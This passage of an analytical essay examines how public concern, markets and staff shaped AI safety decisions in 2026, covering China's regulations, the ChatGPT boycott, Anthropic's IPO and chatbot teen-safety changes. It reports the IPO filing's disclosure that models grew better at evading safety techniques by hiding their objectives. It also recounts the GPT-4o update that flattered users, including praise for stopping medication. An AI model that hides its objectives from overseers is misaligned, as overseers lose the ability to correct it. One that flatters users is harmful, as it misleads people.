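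Fines of at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, can't explain that caution. Companies have more to fear from the authorities' powers to order them to stop offering the service and to summon their legal representatives. App stores also have to check that an app has completed its assessment before they list it. The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how strict a Chinese rule is.

The government was also promoting AI companions. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a Chinese law article, quotes a 2025 State Council policy that called for faster development of companion apps. The new rules follow the same policy and encourage companies to provide companionship for older people and care for children, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The rules' list of prohibitions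 covers the party's worry about political speech as well as a parent's worry about a lonely son. It bans content that endangers national security or encourages people to overthrow the socialist system.

Dong and Wang want regulators to define vulnerable users by mental state as well as age. The rules bar a contented 17-year-old from having an AI girlfriend but allow a depressed 30-year-old to have one, even though the 30-year-old may be in more danger.

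The companion rules were also part of a wider burst of regulation. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, describe several measures that appeared within a few weeks that spring, including ethics reviews for AI, standards for humanoid robots and a draft on digital avatars. Public complaints about chatbots could explain one of these measures, but a common official plan better explains the group.

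### A worker whom AI replaced

In Chinese surveys, many more people fear losing work to AI than losing control of it. The state has responded to the fear of job loss partly through the courts. Yaqiu Wang reports that a Chinese court ruled it illegal for a company to dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job, and that people widely discussed the ruling as a way to balance innovation with labor protection. The employee was probably the Hangzhou quality supervisor who won more than 260,000 yuan.

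Here the complaint clearly came first, because the court could not rule until a worker brought a claim. But the employer paid, and the AI's developer did not have to change anything. If many courts ruled the same way, employers might buy AI more slowly, which would reduce developers' sales without giving them any reason to make their models safer.

The ruling is also convenient for the government because it protects an individual worker and lets the press report that the system is fair, while leaving employers free to adopt AI. A union campaign against automation would put more pressure on employers, but China does not allow independent unions.

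### Where China's frontier safety work came from

Chinese institutions have also begun to address catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control. The table lists the main initiatives that concern developers.

| Initiative | Date | Sponsors | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, updated 2025 | A national standards committee and the state's cyber emergency center | Guidance that does not bind them |
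| AI Safety Commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | An industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides | Voluntary promises to test models before and after release |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | February 2025 | Leading experts, with government support | No testing or rules of its own at launch |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A template that companies may adopt |

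None of these initiatives seems to have begun with public complaints. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of scientists who began worrying about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In 2023, several Chinese experts signed an international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China joined an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study the dangers.

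Some of the Chinese experts then wanted China to have its own institute. They included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. In July 2024, the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute. CnAISDA then brought many of them together and debuted at a summit in Paris.

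CnAISDA was designed mainly to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supported it mostly to give China a part in global discussions, but they think its members are sincerely worried. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

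The companies' commitments also adapted a foreign idea. The industry alliance published them seven months after the Seoul summit, and Singer and colleagues describe them as China's domestic version of the promises made there. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed them, though none of the three had signed in Seoul. CnAISDA convened the meeting at which the alliance presented an update in July 2025, so by then the experts had some influence on domestic policy.

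The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the most demanding of the four. Zhang and colleagues explain that it sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable danger. For example, a developer might test whether its model makes it easier to obtain a harmful biological agent. Approaching a yellow line would call for stronger protections and more oversight, and crossing a red line could lead the developer to restrict further work on the model or keep it from the public. But the framework's sponsors, a nonprofit laboratory and a social enterprise, cannot make Alibaba follow it.

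China's leaders have become more explicit about these dangers. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area to monitor. In July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control," according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements from MIRI, an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI presents the statements as signs that China would cooperate. However, many come from international meetings, where leaders have diplomatic reasons to sound responsible. Binding Chinese rules still deal mostly with content and ordinary security.

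Expert advice and the desire for international standing therefore explain the origins of this work better than public concern does. The leadership's desire for growth helps explain why so little of it is compulsory. Public opinion might still matter if leaders are preparing for how people would react to a disaster. Singer and colleagues expect that a major AI incident could quickly shift officials' attention from promoting innovation back to managing risk. Officials could then put heavy pressure on developers while censors suppressed public discussion of the incident.

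### Whom people believe about AI risk

Officials can also influence which dangers people worry about, partly by deciding who gets to warn them. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment designed to show whose warnings Chinese people believe. Each of 635 adults from an online panel looked at an invented social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post described either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk and was attributed to one of six sources: the government, scientists, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

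Zhang has published the raw data, but the accompanying description gives no results, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether the government is more persuasive than scientists or companies. It will also be able to detect only fairly large differences. About 106 people saw each source. If their credibility ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 (an assumed figure), the margin of error for a comparison between two sources is:

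1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/106 + 1/106) ≈ 0.32 points

Any smaller advantage for the government could easily be due to chance. The margin of error would be even wider for the 12 combinations of risk and source, which had about 53 people each.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted disaster warnings from the government more than warnings from AI. They trusted warnings most when both sources agreed. This suggests that people in China take official warnings seriously, but they might reasonably trust the government more than a chatbot about a flood and still prefer a scientist's opinion to the government's on AI.

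Even a highly trusted government can't make people worry about a danger it doesn't mention. Yaqiu Wang argues that AI is making information easier to control because it helps platforms find coded criticism, identify posts that are about to go viral and spread official messages tailored to different audiences. If she is right, the companies that build AI are also making it easier for the state to decide which complaints about AI the public sees.

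### Quick answers to selected concerns

Some of this record supports the view that Beijing responds to social concerns quickly. The companion rules went from draft to enforcement in less than seven months, whereas the EU took more than four years to get from its first AI Act proposal to its duties for frontier developers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the EU's law is far broader. Still, no American or European law described so far made developers redesign a popular kind of chatbot so soon after people began to worry about it.

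Yaqiu Wang accepts that Beijing can act fast against products it considers harmful, but stresses that it does so "on terms set by the state." Officials decide which concerns count, and people whose concerns they reject have almost no way to keep pressing them. She doubts that this amounts to public influence, because citizens supply information but gain no power over the decision.

Officials' treatment of different worries supports her view. They acted firmly on children's dependence on chatbots, which was easy to address because the government could restrict companion chatbots for minors and still promote them for the elderly. The elite students surveyed in 2024 named surveillance or loss of privacy as their leading AI concern, but officials did not act on criticism of state surveillance and silenced a prominent critic. If the strength of public concern had determined what officials acted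 on, surveillance should have received at least as much attention.

Democratic governments also choose which of their citizens' concerns to act on, as Britain's failure to deliver its promised AI law shows. But British campaigners can publicize the broken promise and try to turn voters against ministers at the next election. In China, a concern that officials reject may return only when ignoring it becomes dangerous.

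Job losses will be a harder test of the two views than chatbots were, because many workers fear losing their jobs and the leadership wants companies to adopt AI quickly. So far the state has protected some individual workers without slowing the technology. If layoffs spread and regulators began to limit what developers could sell to employers, that would be much stronger evidence that public concern can override the state's priorities.

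## Customers, investors and staff as judges of safety

A developer's market reputation depends on customers, investors and employees rather than on officials in Washington or Beijing, but all three groups have reasons to overlook carelessness about safety. Customers want a model that does the job, investors want growth, and employees may own shares.

### When a good reputation pays

A developer that cares only about profit will spend money on safety to please its customers if

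R × c × d × s > K

Here R is the developer's annual revenue, c is the share of customers who care about safety, d is the chance that such a customer can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, s is the share who would switch after finding out, and K is the yearly cost of the safety work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer earns $10 billion, 30% of its customers care, they have a 20% chance of telling the difference, and 10% of those who can tell would switch:

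$10 billion × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = $60 million

The developer could justify spending at most $60 million a year, or 0.6% of its revenue, even though nearly a third of its customers care about safety. Opinion polls mostly measure c, the share of customers who care. If a national scare doubled c to 60%, the justified spending would double to $120 million. An independent test that doubled d would have the same effect on spending without making anyone more worried, so published results like Gray Swan's cheating rates could affect customer pressure as much as a change in public opinion.

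These fractions will vary a lot between customers. A bank can test a model for weeks before it signs a contract, while someone choosing a chatbot on her phone usually goes by what her friends use. If d were 0.6 and s 0.2, as might be true of cautious businesses, the same $10 billion would justify $360 million. The justified amount also grows with revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. That would justify about $400 million with the original fractions.

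The condition counts lost revenue, which overstates what a developer stands to lose, because the developer saves the cost of serving customers who leave. But it leaves out the customers a careful developer may win from its competitors and keep for years. Under the condition, a developer also gains as much from looking safe as from being safe. If a $10 million advertising campaign would convince the same customers, a developer has no commercial reason to spend $60 million on testing.

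### When the customer is another business

Many of a developer's customers build their own products on its models and have their own reputations to protect. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) analyzes such a case, in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it faces a penalty, while the developer has no direct loss.

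The developer moves first by choosing how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally how much to sell. Its cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b / N^β

In this formula, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the amount of useful safety data, b is how expensive accidents are when data is scarce, and β is how quickly more data reduces that expense. If β were 0.5 (an invented figure), an agency would need four times as much data to halve the cost of accidents and 16 times as much to quarter it. N includes the agency's data and the developer's, but the developer's counts for less because it fits the agency's work less closely.

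Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from the others, so each has a reason to keep improving. But competition also shrinks the profits that make safety worth paying for, and in some cases total investment in safety falls as competition increases.

The developer may invest too little. Suppose that extra training would cost it $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each, for a combined gain of $4 million. If the developer can recover only half of the savings through higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly covered the shortfall, but they don't because each bargains with the developer separately.

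The developer has more incentive to invest in safety when more agencies use its model, since the same training helps all of them. It also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because usage fees discourage agencies from using the model. When the developer does more, the agencies do less, but total safety doesn't fall. A legal minimum for the developer or the agencies can raise safety and never lowers it, although very strict rules could cut profits so far that agencies stop using AI or the developer leaves the market.

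These results depend on several simplifications. The agencies are identical, regulators enforce rules perfectly, and AI never lets one agency drive the others out of business. The main analysis has only one developer, so an unhappy agency can't switch to a safer developer. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This restriction matters most for frontier safety. Bad legal advice costs a travel agency money every month, but a model's hidden ability to help someone build a weapon costs the agency nothing until somebody uses it, and even then the victims probably won't be the agency's customers. The analysis therefore gives good reason to expect market pressure against rude, wrong or embarrassing answers, but very little reason to expect it against the dangers that safety frameworks cover.

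### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer protest against a frontier developer in 2026 began with a dispute over a military contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes," which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

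Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that the deal was worth up to $200 million. Users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted instructions for moving to Anthropic's Claude. By the end of Saturday, February 28, Claude was first in Apple's US App Store.

The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The table shows some of those that Lee (2026) published a few days later in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

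| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, February 28 | +295% | The day before |
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, average for February 28–March 3 | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, February 28 | +775% | The day before |
| US downloads of ChatGPT, February 28 | −13% | The day before |
| US downloads of Claude, February 28 | +51% | The day before |
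| US daily users of ChatGPT, after the weekend's fall | −2% | The previous week |
| Worldwide daily users of ChatGPT, March 2 | +3% | The day before |

The 295% rise means that Americans removed the app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. Lee doesn't give the number of people involved, so the rise doesn't show that most users left. The usual daily change of 9% is a poor baseline. If uninstalls double one day and halve the next, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though uninstalls are back where they started. The four-day average is more informative, and it puts uninstalls at about three times their normal level.

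ChatGPT's audience hardly shrank. Its daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so most of the fall was probably the normal weekend dip. Visits to its US website fell more sharply, to 17% below the previous week. Claude gained users quickly, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger. Claude's worldwide users rose 10% on March 2. Even if all of those extra users had left ChatGPT, it would have lost only about 0.17% of its audience (0.10 / 60).

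The boycott doesn't fully explain Claude's rise either. Lee reports that Claude ranked 124th in the App Store in late January, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it ranked 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. The two accounts differ on how high Claude ranked in the following weeks, but in both it was climbing before the Pentagon dispute reached a crisis.

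### What OpenAI changed, and for how long users stayed angry

Sam Altman first defended the agreement, writing that it already prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, the same limits Anthropic had wanted. Within days he conceded that OpenAI had handled the agreement badly. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes him as writing, "We shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday." He announced plans to amend the contract and said that OpenAI's systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens.

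The order of events fits the idea that angry customers changed OpenAI's conduct. But if Altman's first description was accurate, the amendment mostly spelled out a limit already in the agreement. He was also facing public criticism from people who had never paid for ChatGPT. Still, the episode suggests that a developer may act before it loses many customers, because nobody at OpenAI could have known that weekend how large the boycott would become.

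There is little sign that the boycott reduced OpenAI's user numbers for long. In October 2025, Altman said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. The second figure may cover more products than the first, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott. Still, losing some users for a weekend did little harm to a company that was adding hundreds of millions.

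Anthropic's later results also suggest that customers care more about performance. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter and that it struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributes this to model quality, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If the boycott had won Anthropic a large group of loyal customers, a few disappointing models should have done less damage.

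### A different kind of safety

Users who objected to the Pentagon deal worried about what a government might do with a working AI model. Frontier safety is mostly about whether the model could do something dangerous that its developer has failed to discover or prevent. More testing would not have satisfied someone who opposed military surveillance, and a developer could refuse every military contract without testing its models for biological weapons risks.

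The boycott was also an unusually easy case for the reputation condition. One company had refused the Pentagon's terms and another had made a deal, so anyone who read the headlines could tell them apart, and d was close to 1. Installing another chatbot took only a few minutes, and dislike of Trump probably motivated some of the boycotters. Most customers have no idea when two developers differ in how well they test for loss of control, so d may be close to 0 in that case. A strong reaction to the Pentagon deal therefore doesn't mean that customers would react to a missing safety report.

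Anthropic's refusal also shows that customers can punish caution. A government that wants fewer restrictions is a customer too, and it can be worth more than many subscribers. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, more than three times the $60 million in the illustration, as well as its other federal business. A company that expects such losses will think carefully before refusing again, even if the public applauds its first refusal.

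### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which required it to explain in writing how safety might affect its business. A company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus can be sued by investors who lose money, so it has an incentive to list too many. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the length of several technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's 15,600.

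Anthropic's warnings to investors went well beyond the usual ones about competition and lawsuits. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result." It added that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

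The pressure on Anthropic to disclose AI's risks in its IPO filing came from securities law rather than public concern. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. Governments started to require prospectuses after investors lost fortunes in railway manias, and Chakravorti thinks AI needs a second kind, written for the public.

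Anthropic presented its safety reputation to investors partly as a liability. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warned that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It also said it expected to keep speaking out. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

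Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as committing the company to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also points to Anthropic's business plan, which depends on using AI to build better AI and presents failure to do so as a way to lose to competitors. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders believed investors wanted reassurance that safety would not become too expensive. But lawyers prefer dull language in a prospectus, so the filing's tone is weaker evidence than the business plan.

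Investors have little direct power over how careful Anthropic is. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them.

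That leaves investors with the share price and the threat of withholding money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, which makes it hard to threaten in the short run. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic will need investors' goodwill, and investors may care more about the next model's release date than about its safety tests.

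### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before trading began, critics tried to persuade investors and the public that Anthropic didn't deserve its reputation. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By their count, the statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

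The signatories did not all want the same thing. They included Nobel and Turing Prize winners, Thomas Wolf of the AI platform Hugging Face and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Some presumably wanted Anthropic to slow down. Others were more likely objecting to its concentration of power or to what they saw as hypocrisy, since the organizers accused it of both. A long list of signatories can damage a company's reputation and still leave its executives unsure what to change.

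Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic priced them at $83, and the stock closed its first day up 17% (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). That valued the company at about $1.76 trillion (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). The price dropped below $83 within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 Fortune put it at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price.

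These prices can't show how much the statement mattered. Economists usually estimate the effect of news by comparing a share's movement with what its past behavior would predict, but Anthropic's shares had no trading history. The critics also published before the first trade, so there is no earlier market price to compare with. An effect of a few percent would be too small to detect among swings of this size.

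A more basic problem is that investors can believe an accusation without minding it. Someone who thinks self-improving AI will be enormously profitable might be glad to hear that Anthropic is racing to build it first. A share price reflects expected profits, so harm to other people lowers it only if investors expect lawsuits, regulation or lost customers to reduce those profits. For example, investors who expected a court to punish OpenAI heavily for the attack on Hugging Face might well want Anthropic to spend more on containing its agents.

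### Staff who leave

Employees know much more about a developer's safety than customers or investors do, because some of them run the safety tests. They are also expensive to replace and can take their knowledge to a competitor. If concern for its reputation can make a frontier developer handle safety better, employees are probably the group best placed to bring that about.

The best evidence of staff influence is Anthropic. Seven OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, although Nolan reports that personal conflicts also contributed. It now competes with OpenAI and is worth more than a trillion dollars. Unhappy researchers could do this again, which gives every developer some reason to keep them content.

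The resignations of autumn 2026 were on a smaller scale. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken," according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

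Both companies defended what they were already doing. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Anthropic told Nolan it had tried to create a "race to the top," in which AI companies compete on safety, and remained true to its vision. In their replies, neither company named a test or release it had changed because someone resigned.

One resignation matters more as information to outsiders than as a loss of staff, particularly at Anthropic, which had more than 5,000 employees by November. Outsiders who can't inspect a developer's tests can still notice when the person who wrote its safety reports resigns. Coxon's departure made headlines around the world. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanding a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. His resignation may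 have put more pressure on Anthropic through voters and officials than through the labor market.

Resignations can also leave a company less careful. If the ten most worried people on a safety team of 50 quit and the company replaces them with ten who worry less, a headcount would show no change in safety investment, but fewer people inside would object to a risky launch. The researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted that risk in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded employees to go. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed, although he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

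Whether worried employees do more for safety by staying or leaving depends on how much influence they have while they remain. A mass departure would do harm if managers regularly delay models because of their objections. But if managers listen and launch anyway, staying mostly helps the company's reputation. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because no developer publishes how often internal objections succeed.

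Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are former allies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed." These are the people a safety-minded developer wants to hire. But a company with a rising share price can offer undecided researchers a lot of money, and some worried researchers will still prefer the most careful large developer to its competitors.

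### Safety as advertising

Anthropic's idea of a race to the top is that if a careful developer wins customers, others will copy it, and the whole industry will improve without a law. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. But competition can also lower safety standards, as it did when the leading American developers all weakened their pledges to pause.

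Advertising safety to the public may also frighten people away from the entire industry. Gioino (2026) makes this argument in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, reasoning that a company that keeps calling itself the safe one implies that its whole industry is dangerous. The article discusses Anthropic's television advertisement showing a burning house and tombstones, which Altman wrote that he at first took for satire.

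Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am ignored the taboo in the 1980s by promoting its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to the security expert Glen Winn, the disaster finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe."

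Gioino thinks Anthropic's message works on engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, who take its talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence. They are also the people most likely to understand what a safety framework is. A developer that sells mostly to businesses might find it acceptable to frighten some television viewers. That fear does more harm to competitors that depend on consumers, and they get none of the credit for diligence.

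Amodei disagrees that executives' talk about risk makes people dislike AI. He wrote in August that people dislike it because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The timing partly supports him, since most of the rise in American concern came between 2022 and 2023, years before the advertisement. But Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about existential risk raises concern about catastrophe, so repeated warnings could help keep concern high even if they didn't create it.

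The comparison with airlines also leaves out regulation, which kept flying safe after the advertisements changed. Governments license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so an airline has to maintain its engines even if it never mentions safety. Frontier developers face much weaker rules. If they all stopped competing on safety, as airlines did, customers would have even less reason to ask about it, and in most places no inspector would check it for them.

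Fear of AI also drives away fewer customers than fear of flying might. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more of them use it. Customers who distrust every developer equally have no reason to switch, and an advertisement about the dangers of AI in general does little to convince them that some developers are safer.

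### Reputation and open models in China

Market reputation probably influences Chinese developers less, although this conclusion is based more on how they sell their models than on direct evidence. Many of them publish their models' weights, and users choose these models largely for price and performance. A company that downloads a model for free and runs it on its own computers pays the developer nothing, so the developer would lose no revenue if the company stopped using the model over safety concerns.

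Tsoy's analysis reaches the same conclusion. The developer's only reward for safety training is the access fee, which gives it a share of what its customers save. A developer that gives its model away collects no fee, so the model's users bear the cost of making it safer. But Chinese developers also sell hosted versions and cloud services, and they could lose some of that business if they got a bad reputation.

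One advantage of open weights for reputation is that anybody can test the model without the developer's permission. A German manufacturer, for example, can find out how vulnerable Kimi K3.1 Pro is to prompt injection. But if it finds a weakness, it may add its own filter and keep using a cheap model. The manufacturer is then safer, but the developer learns only that customers will tolerate the flaw.

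Chinese consumers seem unlikely to boycott a careless developer, given the "vigilant trust" in the household survey and the fear of being left behind that Zilan Qian describes. Foreign buyers can choose American or European models instead, so they could put more pressure on Chinese companies. But their most obvious worry is whether data sent to a Chinese company will stay private. A hospital in Brazil, for example, can protect its patients' records by running an open Chinese model on its own servers, which gives the developer no reason to test the next model more carefully.

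## What caused particular release and disclosure decisions

A few release and disclosure decisions are documented well enough to trace why the developer made them, which national averages and company scores can't show. For each decision, the claim to test is that public concern changed what the developer did. The claim is supported if a documented link exists and no other explanation fits equally well. It is possible if the timing and motive fit but another cause would have been enough, and unsupported if nothing connects the public to the decision.

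One hypothesis is that public concern influences release and disclosure decisions most when they involve visible harms to people the public can name, and least when they involve dangers that only the developer can measure.

### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. It isn't a frontier developer, but it faced the same concern about minors as OpenAI and went further in response. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, and the company announced new safety features the same day. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers, who could still have open-ended conversations with the characters.

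Pressure from officials increased in the fall of 2025. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children, and Garcia testified in the Senate. California enacted a law on companion chatbots on October 13. On October 28, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25.

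The company said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how such chats affect teenagers, even when content filters work perfectly. Developers rarely cite outside concern so openly as a reason. The main rival explanation is liability, because a judge had refused in May to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. But the lawsuit had been pending for a year while the company made smaller changes, so it explains the timing less well than the threat of new law does. The company could also ban minors without losing many users, since its chief executive said they made up less than 10% of the total. The evidence supports the claim that public concern changed this decision.

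OpenAI moved faster. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on August 26. That day the company published an account of its safeguards and admitted that they can become less reliable in long conversations. It said it had planned to publish the details later but decided to share more right away because of recent cases of people in crisis. On September 16, hours before Adam's father testified in the Senate, Sam Altman described a planned system for estimating users' ages. OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 34 days after the lawsuit.

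OpenAI had probably started work on some of these features before the Raines sued, because software that links family accounts and detects distress is hard to build in five weeks. It also had a corporate reason to hurry, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its restructuring plan, wrote to it about the deaths on September 5. Both are elected, so their letter was also a way for public concern to reach OpenAI. The evidence supports the claim that public concern affected when OpenAI introduced the protections, but it is less certain that OpenAI created them because of that concern.

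Worry about minors also seems to have affected a product OpenAI wanted to sell. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* relays a Financial Times report that the company later halted the project indefinitely, after employees and investors raised concerns about minors and emotional dependence. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first. The known objections came from employees and investors, so this is weaker evidence of public influence than the parental controls.

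In October 2026, OpenAI again acted around the time of a lawsuit. Its *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers on October 30, the same month that eight state attorneys general sued the company over harm to minors. The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI had planned the protections before the lawsuit.

### The flattering model and the people who missed it

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and posted examples of it applauding absurd business plans or a decision to stop taking medication. Altman acknowledged the problem on April 27, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28.

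OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery under control. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

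The evidence supports the claim that users' complaints caused the withdrawal. The strongest rival explanation is that OpenAI's own monitoring might have caught the problem without them, but the company's internal doubts had failed to stop the launch a few days earlier, and its account lists user feedback among the signals it was watching. The complaints were about a product people were using, and most of those who complained need not have been afraid of AI in general.

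In August, customers pushed in the opposite direction. On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less flattering, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Many users hated the change, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within a day, Altman promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer.

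OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system, and hadn't presented the removal as a safety measure. It is fair to say that customers reversed a product decision that would also have reduced the risk of emotional dependence. The people most attached to GPT-4o probably included some of those most at risk. Three weeks later, the Raines sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o for their son's death.

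The evidence supports the claim that public pressure led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, although that pressure opposed safety. The pressure worked through OpenAI's commercial interest, since the company restored the model only for paying users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again, but by then only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day, and the company kept to its decision.

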